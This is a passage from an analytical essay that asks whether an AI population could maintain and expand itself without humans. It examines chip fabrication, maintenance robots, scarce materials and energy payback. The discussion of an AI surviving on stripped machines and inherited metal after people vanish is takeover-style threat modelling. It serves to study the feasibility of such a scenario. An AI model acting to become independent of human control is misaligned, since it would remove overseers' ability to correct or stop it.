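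In 2021, the hobbyist Sam Zeloof made a chip with about 1,200 transistors in a garage, using second-hand equipment and purchased materials. This shows that the basic process can work with very modest tools. But the A100 accelerator has 54 billion transistors, so his chip provides little evidence about whether accelerators could be made that way.

Smaller chips would also help a dirty fab. With 1 defect per cm², a 1 cm² chip has a yield of 37 per cent, so about 235 of the 640 or so chips on a wafer work. Their total area is about 235 cm², roughly the same as that of the 29 large working chips from the cleaner fab. But the AI would have to spread each model over eight times as many chips, with more of the slow connections that Patel describes, and would have to package and test them all.

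Making fewer types of chip would require fewer masks and settings and less test equipment. An AI might use one processor design for both data centres and robots, but it would still need memory, sensors, and chips that control large currents in motors and power supplies. Sharing one design would also make it more exposed to common-cause failures, in which a single flaw affects many machines.

### Writing with electrons

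An electron-beam machine draws the pattern directly on the wafer, so it needs neither EUV light nor masks. It is slow because the beam has to deliver enough electric charge to every part of the pattern. If the resist needs a dose of Q per unit area, the pattern covers an area S, and the beam carries a current I, the writing time is

t = QS / I.

An electron beam would take about 20 days to write one layer on one wafer, assuming a dose of 100 microcoulombs per cm², a pattern that covers a quarter of the wafer, and a current of 10 nanoamperes, which are plausible round numbers for fine work. An EUV machine would take 48 seconds at the 75 wafers an hour that Patel assumes, so the electron beam is about 37,000 times slower.

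That would be far too slow for TSMC, but the site with 100,000 accelerators needs only 690 processor wafers a year. If each wafer had 20 fine layers, the site would need nearly 800 single-beam machines running continuously, and more for its memory. One EUV machine could pattern a year's worth of those processor layers in about eight days.

Using many beams at once would reduce the number of machines needed. Mask makers already use machines with about 260,000 beams, which take around ten hours to write a mask pattern of about 130 cm². At that speed, about 85 machines could handle the processor wafers. But the features on a mask are four times as large as those on the chip, so these machines could not simply write the finest chip patterns directly.

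The Dutch company Mapper came closer to what Byrnes has in mind. It developed a machine with thousands of beams that was meant to write about one 28-nanometre wafer an hour, but the company went bankrupt in 2018. Two machines at that speed could write 20 layers on each of 690 wafers a year. The site would need more wafers than that because each older chip does less computation. One wafer an hour is far too slow for most commercial fabs but could be enough for a small AI population, so Mapper's failure doesn't show that the method is impossible. Mapper still found the machine hard to build, even with the rest of the industry to supply parts.

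An electron-beam machine also replaces only the lithography equipment. The fab still needs equipment for deposition, etching, doping, polishing, cleaning and packaging, as well as pure silicon and chemicals. Byrnes is probably right that the minimum supply chain is much shorter than the present one, but nobody has designed a complete fab around that idea, let alone one whose machines could make their own replacements.

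### How fast equipment could grow

The argument against rapid growth is that even a very capable AI would have to wait for equipment. Patel expects lithography to limit AI computing by 2028 or 2029. By his estimate, chips for one gigawatt of data centres need about 2 million EUV exposures. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year, so making chips for one gigawatt a year would take about three and a half machines. ASML rates its newest standard machine at 230 wafers an hour, which would reduce the number to just over one. Manufacturers' ratings assume favourable conditions, so the real number is probably between the two.

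ASML delivered 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In his interview, Patel predicted about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030. ASML (2026) later reported in its second-quarter results that it had capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to raise that capacity by 30 per cent for 2027 and was considering another 30 per cent for 2028. Both increases together would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year in 2028, two years before Patel expected deliveries to pass 100.

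Even so, the world's stock of machines would grow slowly. Patel estimates that chipmakers already have 250 to 300. Starting from 300, ASML's plans would add 22 to 24 per cent a year, doubling the total in a little over three years. Upgrades and faster new models would add some capacity. New fabs also take time. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports that Intel began installing equipment in 2026, some time after finishing the building, and expects the fab to start operating by the end of 2028.

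Some of this delay comes from human caution. Patel says ASML and its suppliers have not tried to expand as fast as they could, partly because they remember earlier slumps and doubt his forecasts of demand. An AI that controlled the industry could order more machines immediately. It would still have to make and test the mirrors, train or build the specialised workers, and construct the factories, each of which would require its own equipment.

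The shortage of machines is a weaker objection if the AI only had to survive. A population that needed only 690 processor wafers a year could use one EUV machine and strip the others for parts, perhaps for many years, if robots could reach them and the parts stayed in good condition. That would not meet Cotra's definition. To keep growing, the AI would have to build new lithography machines, either copies of ASML's or a slower, simpler design.

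## Robots as the maintenance workforce

In a machine economy, robots would have to do the physical work of technicians, from changing the seals in an etching machine to clearing debris out of a hydroelectric intake. Factories have used robots since the 1960s, but mostly to make things, which is easier than repairing them. A welding arm in a car plant gets the same joint in the same position about once a minute, and engineers have arranged the parts, clamps and lighting to suit it. A repair robot can't rely on these conditions, because the fault may be new to it, the broken part may be behind three working ones, and rust or heat may have changed the part.

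### What a repair involves

If a cooling pump in a data centre starts to leak, the robot has to find the leak, which may be a metre from the pipe where the water is dripping. It then has to work out the cause, since a cracked seal, a loose fitting and a corroded casing can all leave the same puddle. Before starting the repair, it has to decide which valves to close, whether the servers can do without the pump for an hour, and what to do if a bolt snaps.

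The work depends heavily on touch. A technician feels for a bolt hidden behind the casing and can tell from the resistance whether it is turning or about to break. To fit the new seal, the technician presses a rubber ring into a groove without twisting it. A robot would have to carry its tools and the right spare to the pump, perhaps up a ladder, and then do all this before its battery ran out. It would eventually break down too, and another robot would have to repair it.

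Small error rates add up over a long job. A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 30-step repair without a mistake only 74 per cent of the time. A production robot that drops a panel can usually take the next one, but a repair robot that fits a seal badly can flood working equipment.

### Figure's robots at BMW

In the best-known factory trial of humanoid robots, the American robot maker Figure ran its Figure 02 model for 11 months, ending in 2025, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robots picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture to within 5 millimetres, and an ordinary industrial arm then welded them. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that the trial used two robots.

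Figure reported these numbers itself, and some of its earlier claims were exaggerated. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, said that a "fleet" of robots was doing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. In April, Fortune (2025) cited a BMW spokesperson as saying that a single robot was doing one limited chore. BMW's later account, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* (Torka), calls the pilot a success and repeats the figure of 30,000 cars, but contains no reliability data.

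Figure required the robots to load three parts every 84 seconds. At that pace, 90,000 parts would take 700 hours, so the robots apparently spent more than 500 of their 1,250 hours on something else, perhaps waiting for the production line. The company wanted the robots to place more than 99 per cent of loads correctly and to need no human interventions in a shift, but it did not publish results for either target.

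The company also did not publish the number of breakdowns, which it called "minimal", but it said that the forearm failed most often. The forearm has to let the wrist move in three directions while fitting a circuit board and moving cables into a small space that gets hot. In the next model, Figure 03, engineers removed the board and those cables and connected the wrist motors directly to the main computer.

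Even if nothing had broken, the trial would have been too short to prove high reliability. If failures come at a constant rate, 1,250 hours without one would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the mean time between failures is above about 420 hours. Makers of conventional industrial robot arms commonly quote tens of thousands of hours. Figure does not appear to have published a mean time between failures for its humanoids.

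The company stopped maintaining Figure 02 in September 2026. *想改造工厂的机器人，先被工厂改造了* (仲, 2026) reports that most of the robots went into a furnace in Finland because taking them apart one by one would have been too slow and might have delayed Figure 04. Yeniçağ's *Figure 03 insansı robot 9 günde 560 kilometre yol yürüdü* reports that the robots' custom parts were hard to remove. Using the furnace was probably sensible for a company with a newer model to sell, but a self-sufficient system short of motors and chips would need robots that other robots could easily dismantle.

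Figure 03 has since started a job at BMW that is a little closer to repair. It sorts parts that may have shifted or turned in their containers and pulls a heavy cart along the line. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* gives no speed or error rate for this work.

### Sorting packages and picking up objects

In May 2026 Figure broadcast its robots sorting 249,560 packages in about 200 hours, or one every 2.9 seconds, according to NTV's *İnsansı robot dokuz günde 560 kilometre yürüdü* (2026). In an earlier ten-hour contest, a robot sorted 12,732 packages and an intern sorted 12,924. Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* quotes Adcock claiming "zero failures" after the first 30,000 packages, but heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports minor errors, such as a package dropped on the floor. Figure ran the demonstration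 itself and nobody audited it, according to eWeek's *Figure AI's Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages*.

The sorting run is good evidence that a group of humanoids can keep doing a simple job at nearly human speed for more than a week. It is weaker evidence that they could do maintenance, because the robots repeated the same task about a quarter of a million times, while a technician may never see exactly the same fault twice.

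Tests by people who did not build the robot's AI give much lower scores. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four publicly available AI models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Each controlled the same type of robot arm, and the best model took about seven times as long per operation as a person controlling the arm remotely. PhAIL's *The VLA Reality Check* gives results from April 2026 for moving objects between bins. The best model handled 5 per cent as many objects as a person, and the robot ran for about four minutes on average before it needed human help.

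Blocking one of the cameras lowered one model's score by 22 percentage points and another's by only 6. A repair robot would often have its view blocked, sometimes by its own arm. These were public models, and companies may have better ones they have not released for testing. Still, a robot that needs help every four minutes with objects in a bin is far from ready to work alone inside a transformer.

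### Batteries, hands and cables

Short battery life raises the number of robots a job needs, but it is one of the easier problems. Figure 03 runs for four or five hours, depending on the report. 仲 reports that the Walker S1, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, worked for about three hours under a heavy load and then charged for one, so keeping one robot working at all times would take 1.33 robots. UBTECH's next model can change its own battery. Agility Robotics, an American company, claims its new Digit 5 can work for 90 minutes after a nine-minute charge, which would lower that to 1.1 robots. The headline of Le Fil Robotique's *Robot humanoïde Digit 5* (2026) gives a figure of 20 hours for the same charge, but that is probably the total the robot can work in a day.

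Hands are a bigger problem. Companies rarely publish how long robot hands last, but in November 2025 He Xiaopeng, the head of the Chinese carmaker XPENG, said that a humanoid's hand might last only about a month tightening screws in a factory. Replacing it would add almost no repair work if another robot could do it in an hour, but making the new hands would be much harder. If a million robots each wore out a pair every month, they would need 24 million new hands a year, each with its own small motors, sensors and gears.

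Wires wear out too, because each bend weakens the metal a little. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that Reflex, a robot maker in New York, wants its wires to withstand at least 20 million bends. At the pace of Figure's sorting contest, a wire that bent once per package would reach 20 million bends in about 22 months of continuous work.

Figure tested its hardware's endurance in October 2026 by keeping a Figure 03 on a treadmill. The robot walked about 560 kilometres in nine days, taking 1.2 million steps. Newsbeast's *Το ανθρωποειδές ρομπότ που περπάτησε 679 χιλιόμετρα σε 13 ημέρες* reports that it had reached 679 kilometres after 13 days, so its average daily distance over the last four days was about half that of the first nine. A cable powered the robot, and the test put little strain on its hands.

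Robots in commercial use also depend on less visible human work. Agility's Digit has moved boxes at a warehouse in Georgia under a contract signed in 2024. If the conveyor belt stops, Digit can stack boxes to one side and load them later. But Agility's staff must map the building, set up each task, connect the robots to the warehouse's software and deal with faults. A self-sufficient AI would have to do all of this work as well as the lifting.

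### Robots that build robots

On 12 September 2026 UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, where it says robots are building robots. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) gives a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year, at a rate of one every ten minutes. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* stresses that both numbers are design targets. At that rate, the line would take about 1,670 hours to build 10,000 robots, or roughly one eight-hour shift per working day for a year.

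At its planned full speed, the factory would finish a robot every ten minutes, but each robot would take much longer to make. Final testing alone takes more than four hours, so at least 24 robots would be under test at once.

UBTECH's sales are much lower than the plan. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, about as many as the new line would make in four working weeks at full speed. It sold 1,079 in all of 2025, according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. The company has announced the factory's capacity but does not appear to have published its output. Output will depend on demand and production costs, according to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*.

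UBTECH's own robots mostly do logistics at Liuzhou. Its wheeled Cruzr models unload pallets and carry materials to the workstations. People, robot arms and other special-purpose machines do much of the precise assembly. A finished humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws, which workers tighten with help from the arms. If each screw takes five seconds, about 17 people or arms would have to work without a break to finish a robot every ten minutes.

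The factory assembles parts from other companies. A humanoid has dozens of joints, and each typically needs a motor, a gearbox, bearings, a position sensor and control chips. The robot also needs cameras, cables, a battery and a main computer. Sözcü lists batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings, electronics and sensors among the parts available from China's large network of suppliers. UBTECH vice-president Pang Jianxin says in Antena 3's *Roboți care construiesc roboți* that mass production is inseparable from that supply chain.

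The motors need strong magnets, usually made with rare-earth metals, and the gears and bearings need hard steel ground to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. The Liuzhou factory is still in Phase A of the scale that NASA's team proposed for its lunar factory. In that phase, robots assemble copies from finished parts, and Liuzhou has not completed it because people still do some of the assembly. Even a factory with fully automated assembly could stop within days if it no longer received gearboxes.

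Two other Chinese announcements also describe humanoid production without showing that robots can make the parts. In *Automated humanoids production line in place*, Qiu (April 2026) reported that Leju Robotics and a partner had opened an automated line in Foshan with a capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year. XPENG announced in 2025 that it would start mass-producing its humanoid, IRON, by the end of 2026.

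The Japanese company FANUC came closer to unattended assembly more than twenty years ago. According to an often-repeated account from the early 2000s, its robots built about 50 industrial robots a day and could work for up to 30 days without supervision. This is better evidence for unattended production than anything published about Liuzhou. But FANUC could design the parts, tools and workstations to fit one another, and people still supplied materials and maintained the factory. The robots it built were arms that bolt to the floor, so they could not travel to repair other infrastructure, such as a power station.

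Some people expect robots to take over the assembly of humanoids soon. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics lab Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others like itself. He has a commercial interest in the forecast, but it could be right. New robots of one model are all alike and their parts can arrive sorted in trays, so assembling them is much easier than repairing a damaged one.

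### Robots that service infrastructure

Robots can already do some maintenance in data centres when the equipment is designed so that a repair is a simple swap. In tape libraries, which store data on magnetic cartridges, robot arms have fetched and loaded them for decades. Alibaba has used a robot that finds and replaces failed hard drives. Both jobs involve standard parts in known slots, so the robot needs little sense of touch and doesn't have to work out why a part failed.

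AI servers are becoming easier to service. Nvidia says the cable-free trays in its Vera Rubin servers make assembly and servicing up to 18 times as fast as in the previous generation. A robot that could swap these trays might deal with most faults in GPUs and their memory, which caused more than half of the unexpected interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training. Meta's robot trials, however, cover only single actions.

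But a tray that has been swapped out still has to be repaired at a workbench. It may contain one dead chip and several good ones. To reuse a good chip, a robot would have to detach the cooling plate, remove the chip without damaging its thousands of contacts, and mount it elsewhere with an even layer of heat-conducting paste. The building's pumps, chillers, transformers and switches would be even harder for robots to repair, because they are large, vary from site to site, and weren't designed for robotic repair.

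Outdoor robots mostly inspect equipment. A four-legged robot from the Chinese company DEEP Robotics patrols a wind farm in the desert of Ningxia, in northern China, about 10 kilometres from the nearest settlement. It makes two rounds a day of about 80 minutes each. According to 仲, it works with drones to check transformers and switches, then sends the results to a computer system. The robot can find a fault on a site without staff, but it cannot replace a transformer.

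After one of its early robots had worked at an electrical substation, DEEP Robotics made the next model resistant to water and dust so that it could work in the rain. The company later redesigned the charging system because dirt and changing light could stop a robot from finding its charger. A small fault like this would leave a robot without power within hours if nobody came to help.

### Bodies or brains

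Companies have made thousands of humanoid robots, but few do productive work. According to Hindustan Times, the research firm Counterpoint estimates that entertainers, researchers and collectors of training data received more than 60 per cent of the robots shipped between January and June 2026. Cotra and Lee disagreed about whether the main problem is the robots' bodies or the AI that controls them.

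Cotra thinks robots are more likely to be limited by their brains than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. If she is right, a capable enough AI could use many of the robots that already exist, and manufacturers would be adding more each year. Arkhangelskiy's tests support her view for simple picking, because the same arm worked about seven times as fast when a person controlled it. Surgical robots also support it, because surgeons have sewn living tissue for more than twenty years with remote-controlled instruments, most of which gave them little or no sense of touch. Improvements in AI also seem to transfer to robots quite easily. For example, OpenAI's Astra, a model not designed for physical work, taught itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm.

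Lee doubts that current robot bodies would be good enough even with a perfect brain. He thinks their hands are too crude, and that energy use, reliability and repair costs are even bigger problems. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. A robot that goes back to the factory every week with a seized elbow motor would not be worth buying, however clever it was. Figure's forearm failures and He Xiaopeng's estimate for hands both fit his view.

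He concedes that numbers could make up for poor quality. If an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them, but he thinks it would need far more. He also thinks that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if engineers redesigned other machines to suit them, for example by giving those machines bigger knobs.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of Roomba vacuum cleaners, considers touch the central problem. In moderator Clara Collier's summary of his argument, robots lack the sensors to record the signals that guide human hands, so there is no good training data for dexterity. Brooks cites an experiment by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match, even though the hand was as strong and mobile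 as before and the person could still see it.

Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, says that robot hands can be extremely dexterous but can't match the sensitivity of human hands, which can find a single grain of sand. The usual reply is that robots can compensate with other senses, as self-driving cars use laser and radar to make up for weaker vision. Figure 03 has cameras in its palms and fingertip sensors that, according to the company, can detect a weight of about three grams. But a sensor that detects small forces can't necessarily tell which way an object is slipping.

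To test Cotra's and Brooks's views, skilled technicians could operate a robot remotely through its cameras and attempt repairs that neither they nor the AI had practised on that robot. If they usually succeeded where the AI failed, Cotra would be right that the brain was the main limit. If they also failed, but succeeded once they could feel what the robot's hands touched, Brooks would have the better explanation. He would be wrong if an AI trained only on video learned to do delicate repairs as well as one trained with touch.

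Lee's view needs a longer test, because a robot may do a job perfectly on its first day and still wear out too quickly. The test should measure the hours between failures, the robot-hours per repair and the cost of parts over years of ordinary work. If these results stayed poor while AI improved, Lee would be right even if the robots could do every task. A useful trial, which nobody appears to have run, would lock several hundred robots in a building for a year with a fixed stock of spare parts and have them maintain the building and one another.

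## Raw materials, purity and energy

Robots relying on a fixed stock of spare parts would eventually have to make more, which would take metals, gases, very pure silicon and a lot of energy. No element that AI hardware needs is about to run out, but even a plentiful element can be hard to get if few deposits are rich enough to mine or if it is hard to purify.

### Abundance, concentration and purity

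Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by mass, and quartz, its usual source, is common. The rare earths, a group of 17 metals that includes those used in the strongest magnets, are harder to mine. In *Rare Earths*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) summary, Johnston (2026) describes them as relatively abundant but says that minable concentrations are less common than for most other minerals.

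Gallium, which is used in lasers and some power chips, has almost no deposits of its own. *Gallium*, another USGS summary (Schnebele, 2026), puts the average gallium content of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, at 50 parts per million. The world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium, over a thousand times the 900 tonnes produced in 2025. But getting one kilogram means processing at least 20 tonnes of bauxite, which makes sense only for a plant already extracting the aluminium. *By-product metals are technologically essential but have problematic supply* (Nassar, Graedel and Harper, 2015) found that 38 of 62 metals come mostly from processing other materials. A small machine economy that needed one of these metals might have to run a much larger industry to get it.

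For electronics, purity is often the tightest limit. Chips contain so little material that scarcity hardly matters, but they tolerate almost no contamination. Engineers may dope silicon with one boron atom for every 50 million silicon atoms, so one stray boron atom per million would be 50 times the intended dose. To remove such atoms, chemical plants turn crude silicon into a liquid compound, distil it repeatedly and convert it back into a solid. Everything that touches the silicon afterwards must also be extremely clean, including the container it is melted in.

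### Quartz from one small town

That container is a crucible made of high-purity quartz, and most of the best quartz comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene* cites an estimate by the author Vince Beiser that 70 to 90 per cent of the crucibles used worldwide to melt silicon for chips contain Spruce Pine quartz.

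Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, puts the quartz's purity above 99.999 per cent. In April 2025 China announced reserves of more than 35 million tonnes, with a purity of 99.995 to 99.998 per cent in early tests. The Chinese quartz therefore had 20 to 50 parts per million of impurities, compared with fewer than 10. Factories can also grow quartz crystals, which an AI could use if it prioritised survival over price. These crystals cost about $200 a kilogram in 2025, while natural high-purity quartz cost between 50 cents and $12.

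Both Spruce Pine quartz producers shut down on 26 September 2024 because of Hurricane Helene. They suffered minor damage and were back at full capacity in October (Goodin, 2025). No chipmaker appears to have stopped production for lack of quartz, so customers could cope with a gap of a few weeks. But the recovery depended on people, and one producer had said that its restart would depend on rebuilding local infrastructure.

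A small AI population with a stockpile could cope with a much longer gap. The site in the earlier example, with 100,000 accelerators, needs about 2,800 processor and memory wafers a year, which weigh only about 360 kilograms. Even if sawing and rejects wasted two-thirds of the silicon, the site would use perhaps five crucibles a year, so 200 crucibles would last 40 years. But if the population doubled every year, it would run out of crucibles in the sixth year.

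### Neon and helium

The lasers in deep-ultraviolet lithography machines run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Neon makes up about 18 parts per million of the air, so it won't run out, but producing it takes a large air-separation plant to extract it and another plant to purify it. By common estimates, two Ukrainian companies purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon until both stopped when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Much of that neon came from crude gas that Russian steelworks collected.

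Prices rose sharply, but no major chipmaker is known to have closed a fab. Companies had stockpiles, found other suppliers and adjusted their lasers to use less gas. They had reason to prepare because prices had also spiked after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, reports that supplies from Russia and Ukraine were still limited in 2025, while companies elsewhere, mostly in Asia, were opening or planning new plants.

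Fabs use helium to cool wafers, among other purposes. According to Goodin, the world produced about 190 million cubic metres in 2025, including 81 million from the United States and 63 million from Qatar. Qatar's helium is a by-product of its liquefied natural gas (LNG). In February 2026 the Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only way out for Qatar's LNG tankers, and in March missiles hit the gas complex at Ras Laffan.

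Taiwan was badly exposed to the 2026 helium shortage. Its chipmakers bought nearly 88 per cent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). In July, China restricted its own helium exports (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*). By then the United States had become the main source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

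Chipmakers have kept operating so far, with little help from substitutes for helium. In Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (November 2026), the chemist Sophia Hayes said she had not heard of any company closing a plant. The physicist Moses Chan told Marketplace that neon could do the cooling but might cost 10,000 times as much as helium.

Other users have had to accept less helium. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that spot prices tripled and that a supplier offered a University of Chicago laboratory half of what it had used the year before. The semiconductor industry uses only about a fifth of the world's helium, so it can probably outbid many other buyers. But one of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, also rationed its deliveries to the company.

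The market also had spare capacity equal to about half of Qatar's output. Algérie360's *Recomposition du marché mondial de l'hélium* puts world capacity since 2024 at 207 million cubic metres a year and demand at 176 million. Large stocks are hard to keep because a shipping container keeps helium liquid for only 35 to 40 days. Some suppliers have been drawing on helium stored in underground salt caverns.

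Recovery has been slow. Qatar exported 2.7 million tonnes of LNG in October 2026, compared with 6.2 million in February, according to Világgazdaság's *Európának már túl későn jött, de életjeleket mutat a közel-keleti LNG-export* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *Regional war expected to wipe 150 bn cbm off LNG supply* (2026) reports that the strikes disabled about 17 per cent of the country's LNG capacity and that repairs could take three years. Most of the helium shortage is therefore due to ships being unable to reach the supply safely. In Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026), the consultant Phil Kornbluth expected the shortage to end almost immediately if the strait reopened.

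If people vanished, hospitals, welders and balloon sellers would no longer use helium. The helium already stored in caverns could supply a small fab for a long time, especially if the fab captured and reused it. But new helium would require gas wells and refrigeration plants, which the machines would have to run for the helium alone.

### China's export controls

China produced 99 per cent of the world's newly extracted gallium in 2025. It began licensing exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023, banned sales of both to the United States in December 2024, and lifted the gallium ban for a year in November 2025. Despite the ban, American gallium imports more than doubled in 2025 and consumption stayed at about 19 tonnes, according to Schnebele, though the import price was about 60 per cent higher than in 2023. Some of this gallium may have come from China through other countries.

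Germanium, which is used in optical fibre and some chips, became much scarcer. Tolcin (2026) reports in *Germanium* that China exported 7.5 tonnes of the metal in the first nine months of 2025, down from 36.7 tonnes in the same months of 2023. The average European price nearly tripled between those years. Recycling helped, since lens makers routinely recover the germanium they grind off. USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) estimated that a total ban on exports of both metals could cost the American economy about $3.4 billion. The United States imported only about $80 million worth of the two metals in 2025, which shows how much other production can depend on a small amount of material.

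Rare earths are the most serious case for robots, because the strongest magnets for compact motors contain neodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to help them withstand heat. According to Johnston, China mined 270,000 of the 390,000 tonnes of rare earths produced worldwide in 2025. China's lead is larger in the next step, separation. Rare earths are so alike chemically that a plant may need hundreds of stages to isolate one.

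The United States mined 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025. But *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026) reports that all US imports of terbium, a heavy rare earth, came from China between 2021 and 2024. In 2025 no American company produced heavy rare earths in sustained commercial quantities, though at least five were trying to. China banned exports of its technology for processing and refining rare earths in 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so these companies have to develop much of the know-how themselves.

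These controls have stopped some factories. After China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and their magnets in April 2025, Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for about a week because it ran short of magnets. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, warn that China could use its dominance in raw materials, magnets and batteries to stifle production of humanoids and industrial robots elsewhere.

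Geology explains only part of China's position. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) describes China's share of world reserves as small compared with its share of production. A machine economy could in principle build refineries elsewhere, but the American attempts suggest that this takes years even with experts, finance and the support of the rest of the world's industry.

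### Inherited metal

If people disappeared, they would leave behind a lot of refined metal in buildings, cars and cables. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, cites a USGS estimate that people had mined 600 million tonnes of copper by 2015, about 26 years of output at the present rate. Much of it is still in use. If data centres need roughly 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, 1 per cent of the 600 million tonnes would be enough for 200 gigawatts of data centres.

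Scrapped electric cars would also be a source of magnets. A car typically contains a kilogram or two of rare-earth magnets, and estimates for a humanoid robot range from about two to four kilograms, so a couple of cars might supply one robot. The magnets would be the wrong shape, but hydrogen makes them crumble into a powder that a factory can press into new ones.

Recycling loses some material every time. If each cycle recovers a fraction r, the amount left after n cycles is rⁿ. After ten cycles, 35 per cent of the material remains if each cycle recovers 90 per cent, and 90 per cent remains if each recovers 99 per cent. High recovery is hard to achieve because each cycle has several stages, and material is lost at each one. If collection, dismantling, smelting and refining each recover 97 per cent, together they recover only 89 per cent.

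Recycling also supplies a larger share of the material needed by a stable population of machines than by a growing one. With 90 per cent recovery, a population of constant size has to mine a tenth of its material in each cycle. A population that doubles in each cycle needs twice its original material but recovers only 90 per cent of the original amount. It therefore has to mine 1.1 times the original amount, which is 11 times as much as the constant population mines.

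Recovery rates for many metals are far below 90 per cent. Scrap provides about 30 per cent of the American copper supply, but most of that is clean factory waste. Old products supply only about 5 per cent, by Flanagan's figures. *Losses and lifetimes of metals in the economy* (Charpentier Poncelet and colleagues, 2022) calculates how long metals stay in use, counting recycling, before they are lost. Iron and its main alloying metals last 150 years on average, while the speciality metals common in electronics last only 12. Low prices explain some of this, since a few milligrams of gallium are not worth collecting. Machines could recover more, but doing so would use more labour and energy.

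Much of the difficulty of recycling comes from mixed materials. When a shredded car is melted in a furnace, copper from its wiring dissolves in the steel, makes it crack during hot rolling and is very hard to remove. Robots could avoid this by taking out the wiring first, but that would take much longer than shredding.

In theory, separating a metal from a dilute mixture takes very little energy. The minimum work per mole is

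W = RT ln(1/x),

where R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and x the fraction of the mixture that is the wanted metal. For copper at room temperature, this comes to about 0.05 kilowatt-hours per kilogram if the mixture is 1 per cent copper, and 0.15 if it is one part per million. The real cost lies in handling everything else. Grinding ore takes very roughly 15 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so getting a kilogram of copper takes 1.5 kilowatt-hours of grinding in the first case and 15,000 in the second. Thinly scattered metal is still there, but it may not be worth the energy to recover.

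### Energy to rebuild

Using clean scrap saves a lot of energy. Melting scrap aluminium takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to make new aluminium from ore.

Making chips also takes little energy compared with running them. If an advanced processor wafer takes 3,000 kilowatt-hours to make and yields 29 good chips, and each accelerator's memory takes another 300, then each accelerator takes about 400 kilowatt-hours to make. It would use that much in 24 days at 700 watts. These figures are rough and leave out the energy needed to build the fab. But even if the true figure were ten times as high, making an accelerator would still take far less energy than running it for five years.

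A power source can sustain itself only if it produces more energy than its replacement requires. Engineers measure this with the energy payback time, which is the energy needed to make the system divided by the energy it produces in a year. Recent estimates for solar panels are mostly between six months and a little over a year, depending on the factory and the amount of sunshine. If a panel has a payback time of one year and lasts 25 years, making its replacement takes only 4 per cent of its lifetime output.

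The surplus also limits growth. As with the self-copying machines described earlier, the growth rate is f/τ − 1/L, where τ is now the panels' energy payback time and L their life, both in years, and f is the fraction of their output used to make more panels. With τ = 1 and L = 25, using all the output to make new panels would double their number in under nine months. Using 10 per cent for new panels and the rest to run computers and robots would double it in about 12 years.

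Solar power passes this test easily, but payback studies generally leave out the energy that supports the workforce. A machine economy would need robots in place of workers, as well as batteries and replacement factories. If all this raised the payback time to five years, replacing the panels would still take only a fifth of their output. But if only 10 per cent of output went into new panels, as in the last example, the number of panels would shrink.

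Solar panels take materials as well as energy to make. Producing crude silicon uses carbon, usually from coal or wood, to remove the oxygen from quartz. Solar cells also need silver or copper contacts, and growing their silicon crystals uses up quartz crucibles. Without these materials, a solar-powered system could not make a new panel, even if its existing panels produced twenty times the energy needed to replace them.

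### Doing without

Engineers could reduce these problems by designing machines that use fewer materials or more common ones. In *On the materials basis of modern society*, Graedel, Harper and colleagues (2013) examined the main uses of 62 metals and looked for the best substitute for each use. For a dozen metals, the substitutes for their major uses were inadequate or did not seem to exist. None of the 62 had excellent substitutes for all its major uses.

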